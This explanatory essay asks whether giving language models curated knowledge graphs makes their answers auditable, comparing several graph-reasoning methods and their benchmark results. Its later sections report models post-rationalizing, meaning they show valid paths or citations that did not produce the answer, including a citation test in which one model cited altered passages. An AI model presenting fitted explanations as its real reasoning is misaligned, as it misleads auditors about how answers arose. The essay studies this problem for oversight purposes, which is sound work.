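# Does giving a language model a curated knowledge graph make its reasoning easier to audit?

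## Supplying a knowledge graph to a language model, and what an auditor asks of it

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as named links between named things. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, currency, euro). A large language model stores what it learned in training as numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of statements, so a user who asks the model alone gets an answer with no record of the fact behind it. Developers therefore give the model a graph along with the question, and many of their systems show the user the triples or chains of triples that go with the answer.

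Many developers say that supplying a knowledge graph makes a language model more transparent as well as more accurate. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025), which announces a search service that lets language models draw on the Wikidata graph, promises that users can trace the sources a result is "based on". That would be very useful to an auditor, meaning anyone who has to establish why a system gave the answer it gave, but how useful depends largely on what "based on" means.

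### Triples and reasoning paths

*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of deliberately altered graphs, uses the example question "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?" The triples (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, currency, euro) are enough to answer it. Paris, France and the euro are entities, and "capital of" and "currency" are relations. The first triple ends with France and the second begins with it, so they form the chain Paris → France → euro.

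Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, give the standard notation. A graph $G$ is a set of triples $(e, r, e')$, and a reasoning path is a sequence

$$(e_0, r_1, e_1),\quad (e_1, r_2, e_2),\quad \ldots,\quad (e_{n-1}, r_n, e_n)$$

in which every step $(e_{i-1}, r_i, e_i)$ belongs to $G$. Each step is one hop, so the Paris question needs two. Since models can also write out chains that no graph contains, it helps to have a name for the ones that pass this test: a valid path is a path whose every step exists in the graph.

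A valid path can still lead to a wrong answer. If the graph also contains (France, former currency, French franc), then Paris → France → French franc is just as valid as the path to the euro, even though the franc is the wrong answer.

### Where the graph comes from

A curated knowledge graph contains facts that people entered, checked, or took from authoritative databases. Wikidata is the largest open one. In a 2025 announcement, Wikimedia Deutschland said it had about 119 million entries and about 24,000 active volunteers a month. Even Wikidata is not fully curated, since automated programs imported a large share of its data from other databases, and its statements can cite sources but don't have to.

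Biomedicine has more specialised graphs. Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023), in *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, combined 20 existing resources into PrimeKG, which describes 17,080 diseases through 4,050,249 relationships. A later drug-repurposing study, *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, reports that the PrimeKG team merged duplicate entities and mapped drug names to standard vocabularies. The team also recorded indications, off-label uses and contraindications as separate relations, which a careless database would merge, and a hospital auditor would care more about this distinction than about the number of relationships.

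A language model builds the other kind of graph by extracting entities and relations from documents a developer gives it. Every triple is then model output, and checking it means going back to the passage it came from. Sometimes the answering model receives no triples. One example is GraphRAG, a system whose name is now also used for the whole family of graph-based retrieval methods. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes how the system sorts entities into communities, has a model write a report on each, and answers from the reports. An auditor would mostly have to inspect prose.

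Much of the experimental evidence concerns extracted graphs of this kind. Much of the rest comes from academic benchmarks, which use curated graphs but ask general-knowledge questions with known answers. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) evaluate on four common benchmarks in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*. Three of them use Freebase, a graph whose shutdown Google announced in 2014. In one of those three, WebQSP, 1,033 of the 1,639 test questions take a single hop. Results on such questions may not carry over to a hospital that queries a graph like PrimeKG, where the facts are more obscure and less likely to have appeared in the model's training data.

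### Five ways to supply it

In the simplest method, a search component picks triples that look relevant and puts them in the prompt as text, next to the question. Reasoning on Graphs is a variant in which the model first proposes a chain of relations and the system then fetches the matching paths. *LSP-RAG* (2026) writes the method as $a_q = \text{LLM}([q; \mathcal{T}_q^*])$. The model generates the answer $a_q$ from the question $q$ joined to the selected triples $\mathcal{T}_q^*$, but under this formula it can do so without using them.

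An agent can instead explore the graph in steps, as in Think-on-Graph. It starts at Paris, looks at the available relations, follows one to France, and decides whether to continue or answer.

Constrained generation restricts the text as the model produces it. Models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and graph-constrained reasoning blocks every token that would depart from the paths in the graph. In the method Luo and colleagues describe, the blocking ends once the path is complete. The model then proposes an answer without the restriction, and a second, larger model reads several such paths and proposed answers and writes the final answer.

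A learned graph encoder is a small neural network that turns a piece of the graph into vectors and feeds them directly to the language model. The vectors may carry useful structure, but an auditor cannot read them. G-Retriever, one system of this type, also supplies the same piece of the graph as text.

Finally, the model can translate the question into a formal query, which database software then runs. In SPARQL, the usual query language for such graphs, the Paris question becomes two conditions with the country and currency left unknown: (Paris, capital of, country) and (country, currency, currency sought). *KG2Code* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that generates Python code instead of SPARQL, acknowledges that such queries give verifiable answers when the query is correct. But it notes that matching the wrong entity or choosing the wrong relation can make the query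 fail or return nothing. *Wikidata MCP*, a Wikimedia conference talk on tools for querying Wikidata, attributes the difficulty more to meaning than to grammar, because many models write well-formed SPARQL but have a poor grasp of how Wikidata arranges its facts. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) also removes the language model from the last step and uses fixed rules to word the answer.

### Four questions about one answer

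Suppose a system answers "euro" and displays Paris → France → euro. An auditor can ask four things about it.

1. Are the stated facts true?
2. Do they support the answer?
3. Did the answer rely on them?
4. Is anything that mattered left out?

Checking whether a triple is true tests only the database. The auditor confirms France's currency in a source outside the graph. The triple (France, currency, French franc) was true for most of the twentieth century but is now out of date. Wikidata lets editors handle such cases by attaching a date to a statement or marking the most current value as preferred. Two Wikidata items are labelled "Elvis Presley", one for the singer and one for an album, so the auditor also has to check that the entity in the triple is the one the question is about.

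Evidence supports an answer when, taken as true, it justifies that answer. The two Paris triples pass this test. Without the first, the remaining triple, (France, currency, euro), is still true and relevant, but nothing links Paris to France. The evidence is no longer sufficient, meaning complete enough to establish the answer on its own. A valid path can also be insufficient. Luo and colleagues illustrate reasoning paths with Alice, who is married to Bob, who is the father of Charlie, and remark that one could conclude that Alice is Charlie's mother. Both triples exist and the path is valid, but the conclusion does not follow because Alice could be Charlie's stepmother. An auditor can catch this by reading the path, without knowing anything about the model. The check is still necessary when a model writes the answer, because, as *OntoKG-EQ* notes, a generated answer may not follow from the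 context that the system retrieved.

Reliance is harder to audit because it concerns what the system did. An answer relied on a piece of evidence if changing the evidence would have changed the answer. If we write a question-answering system as a function $a = f(q, G)$ of a question and a graph, the answer relied on a triple $t$ if $f(q, G) \neq f(q, G')$, where $G'$ is the same graph with $t$ altered. The difficulty is that a system that ignores $G$ altogether can also be written as $f(q, G)$.

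A model may answer without using the graph because it also has parametric knowledge, which it learned in training and holds in its weights. The training data of almost every language model includes the fact that France uses the euro. Suppose two systems receive the Paris question and the same two triples. One reads the currency off the path, while the other produces "euro" from its weights and would have done so with an empty graph. Both give the correct answer and display the correct path, so the auditor can't tell them apart without changing the graph. If the auditor replaces the euro with the French franc in the supplied graph, the first system answers "French franc" and the second still answers "euro".

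Benchmarks suggest that the second system is realistic. In the Chain-of-Relations experiments, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the WebQSP questions without a graph, and it scored 47.7 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both wrong and missing answers. A model can therefore answer many questions in such a benchmark correctly with or without evidence. Some systems switch between the graph and the model's parametric knowledge by design. Think-on-Graph, for instance, can answer from parametric knowledge when its search reaches its depth limit.

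An auditor wants a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. It warns that a judge shown a prediction about reoffending and an explanation for it may take the explanation for the model's real reasoning. The Paris path is very plausible, but nobody can see directly whether it is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the decision process is not observable, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy. Accuracy is a poor proxy. *RFEval* (2026) planted wrong reasoning in models' working and measured how far their answers followed from the reasoning they stated. After controlling for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy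 and faithfulness was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Those tests concerned written reasoning rather than graphs, but an auditor who takes a correct answer as evidence that the model relied on the graph is also inferring faithfulness from accuracy.

Researchers also use "faithful" in other senses, which causes confusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes researchers for confusing faithfulness to the model's decision process with faithfulness to the input, meaning whether the output matches what the user supplied. Luo and colleagues call a reasoning path "faithful" if the graph contains it, which is to say that the path is valid. A system can guarantee valid paths without establishing whether any of them produced the answer.

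The remaining problem is that the displayed path can omit part of the reasoning. In the Paris example, the question says "is used" in the present tense, and some part of the system interpreted that as the relation "currency" rather than "former currency". The path records the result of that choice but not how the system made it. Paths omit more when the questions are harder. Liu and colleagues use the example "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?" Typical agents find candidate directors by walking the graph, then rely on the model's parametric knowledge to decide who is American. In their illustration, the model wrongly classifies Tom Hooper, who is British, as American. Every step in the path from the Oscar to Hooper could be true, and the answer would still depend on an error that the path doesn't show.

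Their example contains another, earlier omission. The graph lists 97 winners of the award, and an agent that keeps the three most promising entities at each step drops 94 of them before looking at any director. An auditor who sees only the paths the agent kept cannot tell that the list of directors is incomplete, or why.

Testing for reliance does not close this gap. If altering the France–euro triple changes the answer, the triple mattered, but other things may have mattered too. So a correct answer with a correct path establishes truth and support, but it doesn't establish reliance or rule out omission.

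### Three positions

The first position is that a graph makes a model's reasoning easier to audit because it gives people explicit facts and paths to check, where they would otherwise have only weights and fluent text. The second is that a displayed path can be true and support the answer without having produced it, so showing the path may give an auditor unwarranted confidence in the system. The third is that a formal query over the graph should determine the answer, and the language model should only translate the question and perhaps word the result.

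## The case that graph-grounded reasoning can be inspected

The benefit of a graph is clearest when an answer is wrong, because the path shows whether the model or the graph needs repair. If a model without a graph answers "French franc" to the Paris question, nobody can point to the place in its weights that holds the mistake. If the model works from a graph and displays Paris → France → French franc, a developer can read the relations on that path. If the second relation is "former currency", the graph is correct and the model picked the wrong relation. If it is "currency", the triple is out of date, and an editor can replace it with (France, currency, euro).

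Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) make this argument most directly in *Think-on-Graph*. They call reasoning paths explicit and editable, and say that people can use them to trace an output to its origin and correct it. They also point out that editors can update a graph often, while updating a language model's internal knowledge is slow and expensive.

The argument depends on facts being discrete, so that an editor can change one triple and leave the rest alone. It also depends on the graph's facts being more reliable than the model's own statements. Luo and colleagues, who developed graph-constrained reasoning, judge a model's reasoning against the graph, arguing that people have usually verified its facts. That assumption is reasonable for much of a curated graph, but much weaker for a graph that a model extracted from text.

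Most current versions of the argument go back to three methods from 2023 and 2024, which differ mainly in how tightly they constrain the paths the model writes.

### Reasoning on Graphs: plan, retrieve, answer

In *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a plan before the system looks anything up. The plan is a relation path, a sequence of relations with no entities. For the Paris question, a good plan is "capital of", then "currency". Ordinary search code starts at Paris and collects every path in the graph that follows those relations, which here gives Paris → France → euro. The model reads the question and all the collected paths, then writes the answer.

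The plan leaves out entities because relations change less often. If France adopts a new currency, the relation "currency" will still be there, so the same plan will fetch the new fact once someone edits the graph.

The method writes the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$, given a graph $G$, as a sum over possible plans $z$:

$$P_\theta(a \mid q, G) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} P_\theta(a \mid q, z, G)\; P_\theta(z \mid q)$$

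Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathcal{Z}$ for the set of plans. $P_\theta(z \mid q)$ is the probability that the model writes plan $z$, and $P_\theta(a \mid q, z, G)$ is the probability that it gives answer $a$ after the system has used that plan to search the graph. Suppose the model writes the "currency" plan with probability 0.8 and the "former currency" plan with probability 0.2, and answers "euro" with probability 0.95 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The total probability of "euro" is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. In practice, the system takes the three most probable plans instead of summing over all of them, and gives the model all the paths they retrieve.

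The plan is useful to an auditor because it shows how the model interpreted the question. An auditor who sees "former currency" in the plan can reject it without checking any facts about France.

The formula also shows a weakness: the graph $G$ does not appear in $P_\theta(z \mid q)$, because the model writes the plan from the question alone. The plan can therefore include a relation that the graph lacks, or a sequence of relations that matches no path from the entities in the question. To make this less likely, the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on plans taken from the graph. Each plan was a shortest sequence of relations linking an entity in the question to a known correct answer. This rewards plans that reach the right answer, whether or not their relations justify it. The example of Alice, Bob and Charlie, which this paper also uses, has the same problem,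 because the plan "married to", then "father of" would return Alice's stepchildren as her own.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on WebQSP and Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), a harder benchmark that also uses Freebase. They measured Hits@1, the share of questions whose first answer is correct. Their system scored 85.7% on WebQSP and 62.6% on CWQ, while ChatGPT without a graph scored 66.8% and 39.9%.

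They also tested the system with parts removed or replaced, and these results are more useful to an auditor than the headline scores. The F1 score on WebQSP fell from 70.8 to 49.7 without any retrieved paths, and to 35.2 with randomly chosen paths. This is decent evidence that the content of the paths affects the answers overall, although it can't identify which individual answers depended on them.

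Another of these tests skipped the model's last step, after retrieval, and counted the end of every retrieved path as an answer. Precision (the share of given answers that are correct) fell from 57.7% to 18.9% on CWQ. The model evidently discards many paths in that step, and the graph doesn't record why. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to name the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. The system retrieves two paths with identical relations, both passing through the St. Louis Cardinals. One ends at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium, where the team does its spring training. The model correctly picks Busch Stadium and cites the matching path. An auditor can confirm that path, but it doesn't show why the model rejected the other one.

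### Think-on-Graph: a search with a record

Think-on-Graph does not commit to a plan in advance. It uses beam search, which extends several partial paths at once and keeps only the most promising few after each step. The model decides which ones are promising. The procedure is as follows:

1. The model picks out the entities in the question.
2. Database queries fetch every relation attached to those entities. The model scores the relations for relevance and keeps the best three.
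3. Further queries fetch the entities at the other end of those relations, and the model again scores them and keeps three.
4. The model judges whether it can now answer. If it can, it writes the answer. If not, the search continues from the new entities, up to a depth of three.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the majority party in the country whose capital is Canberra. In the first round, the model keeps the relations "capital of", "country" and "territory", which lead to Australia and the Australian Capital Territory. The graph has no "majority party" relation for Australia, so a system that depended on it would fail. Think-on-Graph instead finds (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese), and the model supplies Albanese's party from its parametric knowledge.

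With $N$ paths kept and a maximum depth of $D$, a question takes at most $2ND + D + 1$ calls to the model. Each round needs up to $N$ calls to choose relations, $N$ to choose entities and one to judge whether the evidence is enough. A final call writes the answer. For $N = D = 3$ the maximum is 22 calls, though the average on CWQ was 14.3. Making this many calls is expensive, but each one leaves a record of a decision that a developer can store and an auditor can read. The record includes the paths the model kept and the score it gave each one. The model wrote these scores because it was asked to, so they show how it ranked the paths but not why.

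The method needed no training. With GPT-4, it beat all the earlier results the researchers list on six of nine benchmarks. It scored 82.6% on WebQSP, compared with 67.3% for GPT-4 reasoning step by step without a graph. On CWQ, the better of two variants scored 69.5%, compared with 46.0%.

The paper illustrates traceability with a question about the spring training stadium of the team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic. The system answers "Bright House Field", an outdated name, and displays the path Phillie Phanatic → Philadelphia Phillies → Bright House Field. When it rechecks its paths, it flags the triple (Philadelphia Phillies, arena stadium, Bright House Field) as the likely cause of the error. The user can then have the model correct the triple and answer again. Sun and colleagues conclude that a language model can improve a knowledge graph as well as use it.

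The example does support part of the claim. The path contains only two triples, which greatly narrows the search for the error. But the paper's correction is also wrong. It gives the stadium's name as Spectrum Field, which the ballpark had stopped using in 2020, three years before the paper appeared. New Bing, a search engine that the researchers included for comparison, gave the current name, BayCare Ballpark. So the path helped locate the error, but finding the right name required an up-to-date source outside the graph.

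The path has another problem, which the correction doesn't fix. It leads to the right ballpark but doesn't establish that the Phillies use it for spring training. "Arena stadium" is a general relation for the grounds a team uses, which also led from the Cardinals to both Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium. The benchmark's reference query uses a separate relation for training grounds.

This may be fairly common. For questions the system answered correctly, Sun and colleagues compared the relations in its paths with those in the reference queries. On average across three benchmarks, about 30% of these answers had paths with exactly the reference relations, and about 21% had paths with none of them. They take the second figure as a sign that the system discovers new routes to the answer. Some of these routes are probably good, since a graph can contain more than one proof of the same fact.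 But their example of a new route is the baseball path, so an auditor should read such paths before counting them as evidence.

The paper gives only this worked example of correctability and reports no success rate. Later experiments on altered graphs examine whether models reliably follow a triple after someone has changed it.

### Graph-constrained reasoning: only paths that exist

Linhao Luo led both *Reasoning on Graphs* and the later work on graph-constrained reasoning, which first circulated in 2024. Luo and colleagues cite an analysis that found 33% hallucination errors in the earlier method's reasoning. Partly in response, they designed the new method to prevent the model from writing a path that isn't in the graph.

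The system starts from the entities in the question and collects every path within a set number of hops, usually two. It writes each path as text, splits the text into tokens, and stores the token sequences in a prefix tree (or trie), where those that begin the same way share a branch.

A small example makes the mechanism clear. Suppose the graph has four triples: (Paris, capital of, France), (Paris, river, Seine), (France, currency, euro) and (France, former currency, French franc). There are four paths within two hops of Paris. If we treat each name and relation as a single token, the tree looks like this:

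```
Paris
├── capital of ── France
│                 ├── [end]
│                 ├── currency ── euro ── [end]
│                 └── former currency ── French franc ── [end]
└── river ── Seine ── [end]
```

The model starts at "Paris" and may continue only with "capital of" or "river". If it chooses "capital of", the only possible next token is "France". It can then stop, write "currency" or write "former currency". Suppose that its own probabilities at this point are 0.5 for "money", 0.3 for "currency", 0.15 for "former currency" and 0.05 for stopping. Without the graph, it would probably write "money". But this graph has no "money" relation, so the tree has no branch for it. The system sets that probability to zero, and "currency" becomes the most likely choice. After "currency" the only branch is "euro", so the model has to write it even if it gave "dollar" a higher probability.

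The model can therefore state only facts that are in the graph, but it still selects which ones. The tree allows it to choose "former currency" and end at the French franc.

In symbols, the probability of writing a path $w$ followed by a candidate answer $a$ is

$$P_\phi(a, w \mid q) = P_\phi(a \mid q, w)\;\prod_{i=1}^{|w|} P_\phi(w_i \mid q, w_{1:i-1})\; C_G(w_i \mid w_{1:i-1})$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th token of the path and $\phi$ stands for the weights of the model that writes it. The constraint $C_G$ equals 1 if the path so far, including the new token, is the beginning of some stored path, and 0 otherwise. A single zero makes the whole product zero. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026), which adapts the technique to run fast on specialised chips, describes the usual implementation: software sets the logarithm of a blocked token's probability to minus infinity.

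*ReFactX* (2025) presents a system that writes Wikidata facts in this way, and gives an example with smaller tokens. The model writes the film director Danny Boyle's birth year, 1956, one piece at a time, and the tree blocks every digit that would lead to a different year.

In the main experiments, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained for this task, wrote ten paths for each question, each followed by a candidate answer. ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini then read all ten and wrote the final answer. With GPT-4o-mini, the system gave at least one correct answer to 92.2% of WebQSP questions and 75.8% of CWQ questions. It also needed only two model calls per question on WebQSP, while Think-on-Graph needed an average of 11.6.

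The researchers also tried the system on graphs it had not trained on. On 100 medical exam questions with a medical graph, GPT-4o-mini improved from 75% to 79%, and ChatGPT from 64% to 66%. These are differences of only four and two questions, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work in a hospital.

### What "zero hallucination" covers

Luo and colleagues claim "zero hallucination" for graph-constrained reasoning, by which they mean only that every path is valid. A reader who knows only the phrase would probably expect more, for example that the system never states anything false or never answers without evidence.

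The guarantee covers only the path, because the equation applies the constraint $C_G$ only to the path's tokens. The small model could therefore write Paris → France → euro and then propose "French franc". The second model can write any final answer, including one that no path leads to.

| Output | Which model writes it | Must it match the graph? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning path | The small trained model | Yes |
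| Candidate answer | The small trained model | No |
| Final answer | The large general model | No |

The system can still answer incorrectly, as two failure cases in the paper show. One question asks which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented. The system produces a valid path to Queensland, but the path is about the government position she held. It answers "Queensland", when the correct answer is the district of South Brisbane. Another question asks who plays Ken Barlow in the television series *Coronation Street*. The graph doesn't contain the actor's name, and the system answers "Ken Barlow".

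Even one of the paper's successful examples has a gap in its reasoning. The question is who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is. The path goes from Ferguson to his son Thomas, and from Thomas to a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct and both triples are in the graph, but they don't show that the two are married, since unmarried people can also have a child together.

The researchers also ran the system without the constraint. On WebQSP, both accuracy and path validity fell. On CWQ, accuracy hardly changed, but the share of correct answers with a valid path dropped from 100% to 48.1%. Luo and colleagues read this as proof that a model's reasoning can be untrustworthy even when its answers are right, which seems correct. But the result also makes it harder to treat the path as the source of the answer, since forcing the paths to be valid hardly affected accuracy on CWQ. In their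 survey of graph-based systems, Liu and colleagues conclude, more narrowly, that path validity and answer accuracy measure different properties.

### What a mechanical check can settle

Even if the final answer is unrestricted, anyone can check the reasoning path mechanically. A short program can split the path into triples, look each one up in the graph, and confirm that the first starts at an entity in the question and that each later one starts where the previous one ended. The check needs no language model and gives the same result every time. Ten paths of two hops each require at most 20 lookups. No comparable procedure exists for a paragraph of free text, because the checker would first have to work out what it claims.

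The check can reveal errors in the reasoning even when the answer is correct. When the researchers removed the constraint and asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the model wrote a path giving his birthplace as Tampa and then answered "Mobile, Alabama". That answer is correct and would have passed an accuracy test, but a single lookup shows that the graph has no triple giving Tampa as his birthplace.

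The errors that pass the check are also easier to find. A reader doesn't need to know Australian politics to see that a path through a government position doesn't answer a question about an electorate. Proponents can fairly say that constrained generation removes invented steps completely and leaves many of the remaining mistakes where a careful reader can see them. A program can confirm that the triples about Ferguson's son exist, but a person still has to notice that they don't establish a marriage.

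Later methods have added more mechanical checks. Liu and colleagues describe OntGQA, which checks that entities and relations have compatible types, and Conformal Path Reasoning, which gives a statistical guarantee about sets of paths under certain assumptions about the data. They list alignment with the user's intended question as a separate requirement, and none of these checks covers it.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

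Prefix-tree decoding is also used for tasks other than question answering over graphs. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) applies it to choosing one label from a very long list. Across 24 combinations of model and dataset, every constrained output was a valid label, and constrained decoding was the most accurate method in 21. Without the constraint, at least 95% of outputs were valid in only 8 combinations.

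*To Know is to Construct* (2026) uses a prefix tree to control what an AI agent retrieves from its own memory. When the agent meets a new concept, the model adds it to the tree by writing freely. A valid path therefore consists of things the model wrote earlier rather than curated facts, so its validity gives an auditor less assurance than it would in a curated graph.

Other projects record where a statement came from. *KG-TRACES* (2025) instructs the model to separate factual knowledge from inferred knowledge as it reasons over the supplied paths. An auditor can compare the statements labelled factual with the graph, though the model also produces the labels. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) covers graphs that a model extracts from documents. It attaches a supporting excerpt to each entity and relation and logs the edits made during construction.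 The paper states that these controls do not guarantee correctness. They do let a reviewer compare each triple with the passage behind it, which brings extracted graphs closer to what proponents mean by "sourced" facts.

*RouterKGQA* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most relevant successor for an auditor. It returns to planning a sequence of relations, but tests each plan by running it on the graph. If a plan produces no result, a larger model repairs it. The plan also includes conditions. For "Which U.S. president graduated from Harvard and assumed office after 2000?", the conditions are a link to Harvard and a starting date of 2000 or later. The system turns the plan and its conditions into a database query, which returns the answer. An auditor can therefore read parts of the system's interpretation of the question that a sequence of relations alone leaves out.

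But if the full query fails, the system drops conditions one type at a time and tries again. A user who sees only the answer wouldn't know that the system had dropped the Harvard condition, so the record has to include the final query.

Yuan and colleagues also reran the three earlier methods on the same copy of Freebase, which allows a fairer comparison than the original papers do. Their Hits@1 counts a question as answered correctly if any predicted answer is right.

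| Method | WebQSP Hits@1 | WebQSP F1 | CWQ Hits@1 | CWQ F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 77.20 | 50.04 | 60.67 | 41.90 |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 86.18 | 70.24 | 61.71 | 54.98 |
| Graph-constrained reasoning | 91.68 | 75.27 | 74.64 | 62.94 |
| RouterKGQA | 91.15 | 86.38 | 89.66 | 83.78 |

On WebQSP, RouterKGQA finds a correct answer about as often as graph-constrained reasoning, but its F1 score is 11 points higher. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain to the conditions, which filter out wrong answers that would otherwise appear beside the right ones. The models tested are old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, and they measure accuracy, not how easy a system is to audit.

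Direct evidence that graphs help auditors is much scarcer. *Auditable by Construction* (2026), which proposes a graph-based system for corporate finance, reports a figure for valid paths, but this only confirms that the system recorded a path for each item it selected. Nobody separately checked that the steps in each path connect or that every step exists in the graph. Proponents rely on this mechanical check, which only helps if someone runs it. The paper also acknowledges that its evaluation didn't measure whether the record saves reviewers time, makes them more confident or helps them catch errors they would otherwise miss. It says researchers need to measure such effects before anyone can claim the practical benefit.

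## The case that a displayed path may not be the reason for the answer

A reviewer can look up every triple in a path, confirm that the steps connect, and still not know whether the path had anything to do with the answer. Sceptics build their case on this gap:

1. A language model can answer many questions correctly from parametric knowledge, without a graph.
2. When an answer is correct, a large graph often contains a valid path that ends at it. A system can therefore display such a path wherever the answer came from.
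3. The path looks the same whether the model derived the answer from it or already had the answer and chose a path to match.
4. A path is a faithful explanation only if it reports what actually produced the answer.
5. Therefore, a correct answer displayed with a valid path that supports it may still lack a faithful explanation, and nobody can tell from the path alone.

This conclusion leaves open how often models fit paths to answers. It applies only where the language model writes the final answer, not where database software computes it from a formal query. Where it does apply, much of the confusion concerns the fourth premise, because many researchers who build such systems use "faithful" to mean something else.

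### Two meanings of "faithful"

*Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) defines the first meaning of "faithful". It calls a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, faithful if the graph contains a path "starting from the question and ending at the answers".

The second meaning of faithfulness comes from interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses the field's standard definition, which is the extent to which an explanation "accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's prediction".

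The first definition compares the explanation with the graph, and the second compares it with the model. If a model produces "euro" from its weights and displays Paris → France → euro, the explanation satisfies only the first. Zaman and Srivastava's experiments include an explanation that satisfies only the second. They edited two copies of a model so that one treated the singer Rihanna as a researcher and the other treated her as a lawyer. Both copies should now answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. "Rihanna is a researcher" faithfully explains the first copy's answer but not the second's, even though the statement is false and no accurate graph would contain it.

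The first definition, from Nguyen and colleagues, requires faithful reasoning to end at the correct answer, so a wrong answer can never have a faithful explanation in their sense. But an auditor investigating a wrong answer needs an accurate account of how the model went wrong. If a model actually reached "French franc" by following the relation "former currency", a path recording this would provide that account, yet it would count as unfaithful under the definition.

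Papers on graph systems usually state which meaning they intend, but their wording makes the two easy to confuse. Luo and colleagues claim "zero hallucination" for graph-constrained reasoning only in the sense that its paths are valid, but the sentence that defines the term also describes the result as aligning the "reasoning process" with real-world facts. A reader used to the second meaning would think the path was the process that led to the final answer.

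*Reasoning on Graphs* has a similar problem. Luo and colleagues use the term "faithful plan" even for the relation paths in their training data, which they found by working backwards from known answers. That is a sensible way to produce training data, but sceptics worry about explanations found in exactly this way.

### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

The 2024 study by Nguyen and colleagues is an early measurement of how often right answers come with bad reasoning, though its models are so old that it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers used the knowledge graph only to check the reasoning and did not give it to the models, which had to answer from what they had learned in training.

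Six models wrote structured reasoning for 1,421 questions from CWQ and 1,813 from GrailQA, another benchmark based on Freebase. Every question needed at least two hops. Software matched each written step to the most similar triple in Freebase and rejected the step if the similarity was too low. It then checked whether the matched triples formed a connected path from the question to the correct answer.

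On CWQ, ChatGPT's F1 score was 49.9 out of 100 for its answers but 37.1 for its reasoning. Vicuna, an open model with 33 billion parameters, scored 44.5 for its answers and 15.9 for its reasoning. Across the six models, the average gap between answers and reasoning was 15.76 points on CWQ and 16.44 on GrailQA.

These gaps probably overstate the problem. Two experts reviewed 100 of ChatGPT's responses, and their judgements imply that about 14% of the responses the software marked as unfaithful were fine. The method also assumes the graph is complete, so it counts true statements missing from Freebase as errors.

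Nguyen and colleagues report that the gap grows with model size, and suggest that larger models may not need to reason to get the answer. The scores broadly fit this pattern on GrailQA but not on CWQ, where ChatGPT had a slightly smaller gap than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and Vicuna had by far the largest.

The study supports the claim that models can reach correct answers without valid reasoning, but it can't show how a model behaves when it has a graph to work from. Constrained generation would raise the reasoning scores by removing invented steps, but the model might still arrive at its answers the same way as before.

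### Citations that match an answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in systems that cite documents. It counts a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the claim and causally affected it.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One retrieved document gives Berlin as the capital, and another describes Berlin's nightlife. A model that answers "Berlin" and cites the first document may have read the answer there. Or it may have already known the answer and picked a document that agreed with it, which they call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. A reader would be suspicious only if the model cited the nightlife document.

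To look for post-rationalization, they tested Command-R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They used 1,444 real search questions and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered a question with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*, for example, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages.
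2. The researchers took the cited words, "Carl Weathers", and added them to the end of another passage. In this example, it was a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answered the question again, with the altered passage among its documents.
4. If the original words reappeared in the new answer, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for them.

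In this example, it cited the Nixon passage along with the original two. The overall results depended heavily on which kind of passage the researchers had altered:

| Altered passage | Answers that repeated the original words | Altered passage cited |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

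In the worst of the three conditions, the model cited 57% of the altered passages. The paper's abstract reports this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the figure does not estimate how many citations are unfaithful in ordinary use.

It is also unclear how misleading the altered passages were, since a passage on the right topic might help to answer the question once it contains the missing name. Given only the altered passage, the model reproduced the original words in 14–21% of cases, compared with 30–43% when given passages it had originally cited. The researchers had expected the figure for altered passages to be near zero. The altered passages were therefore worse evidence than the originals, but some may still have been useful.

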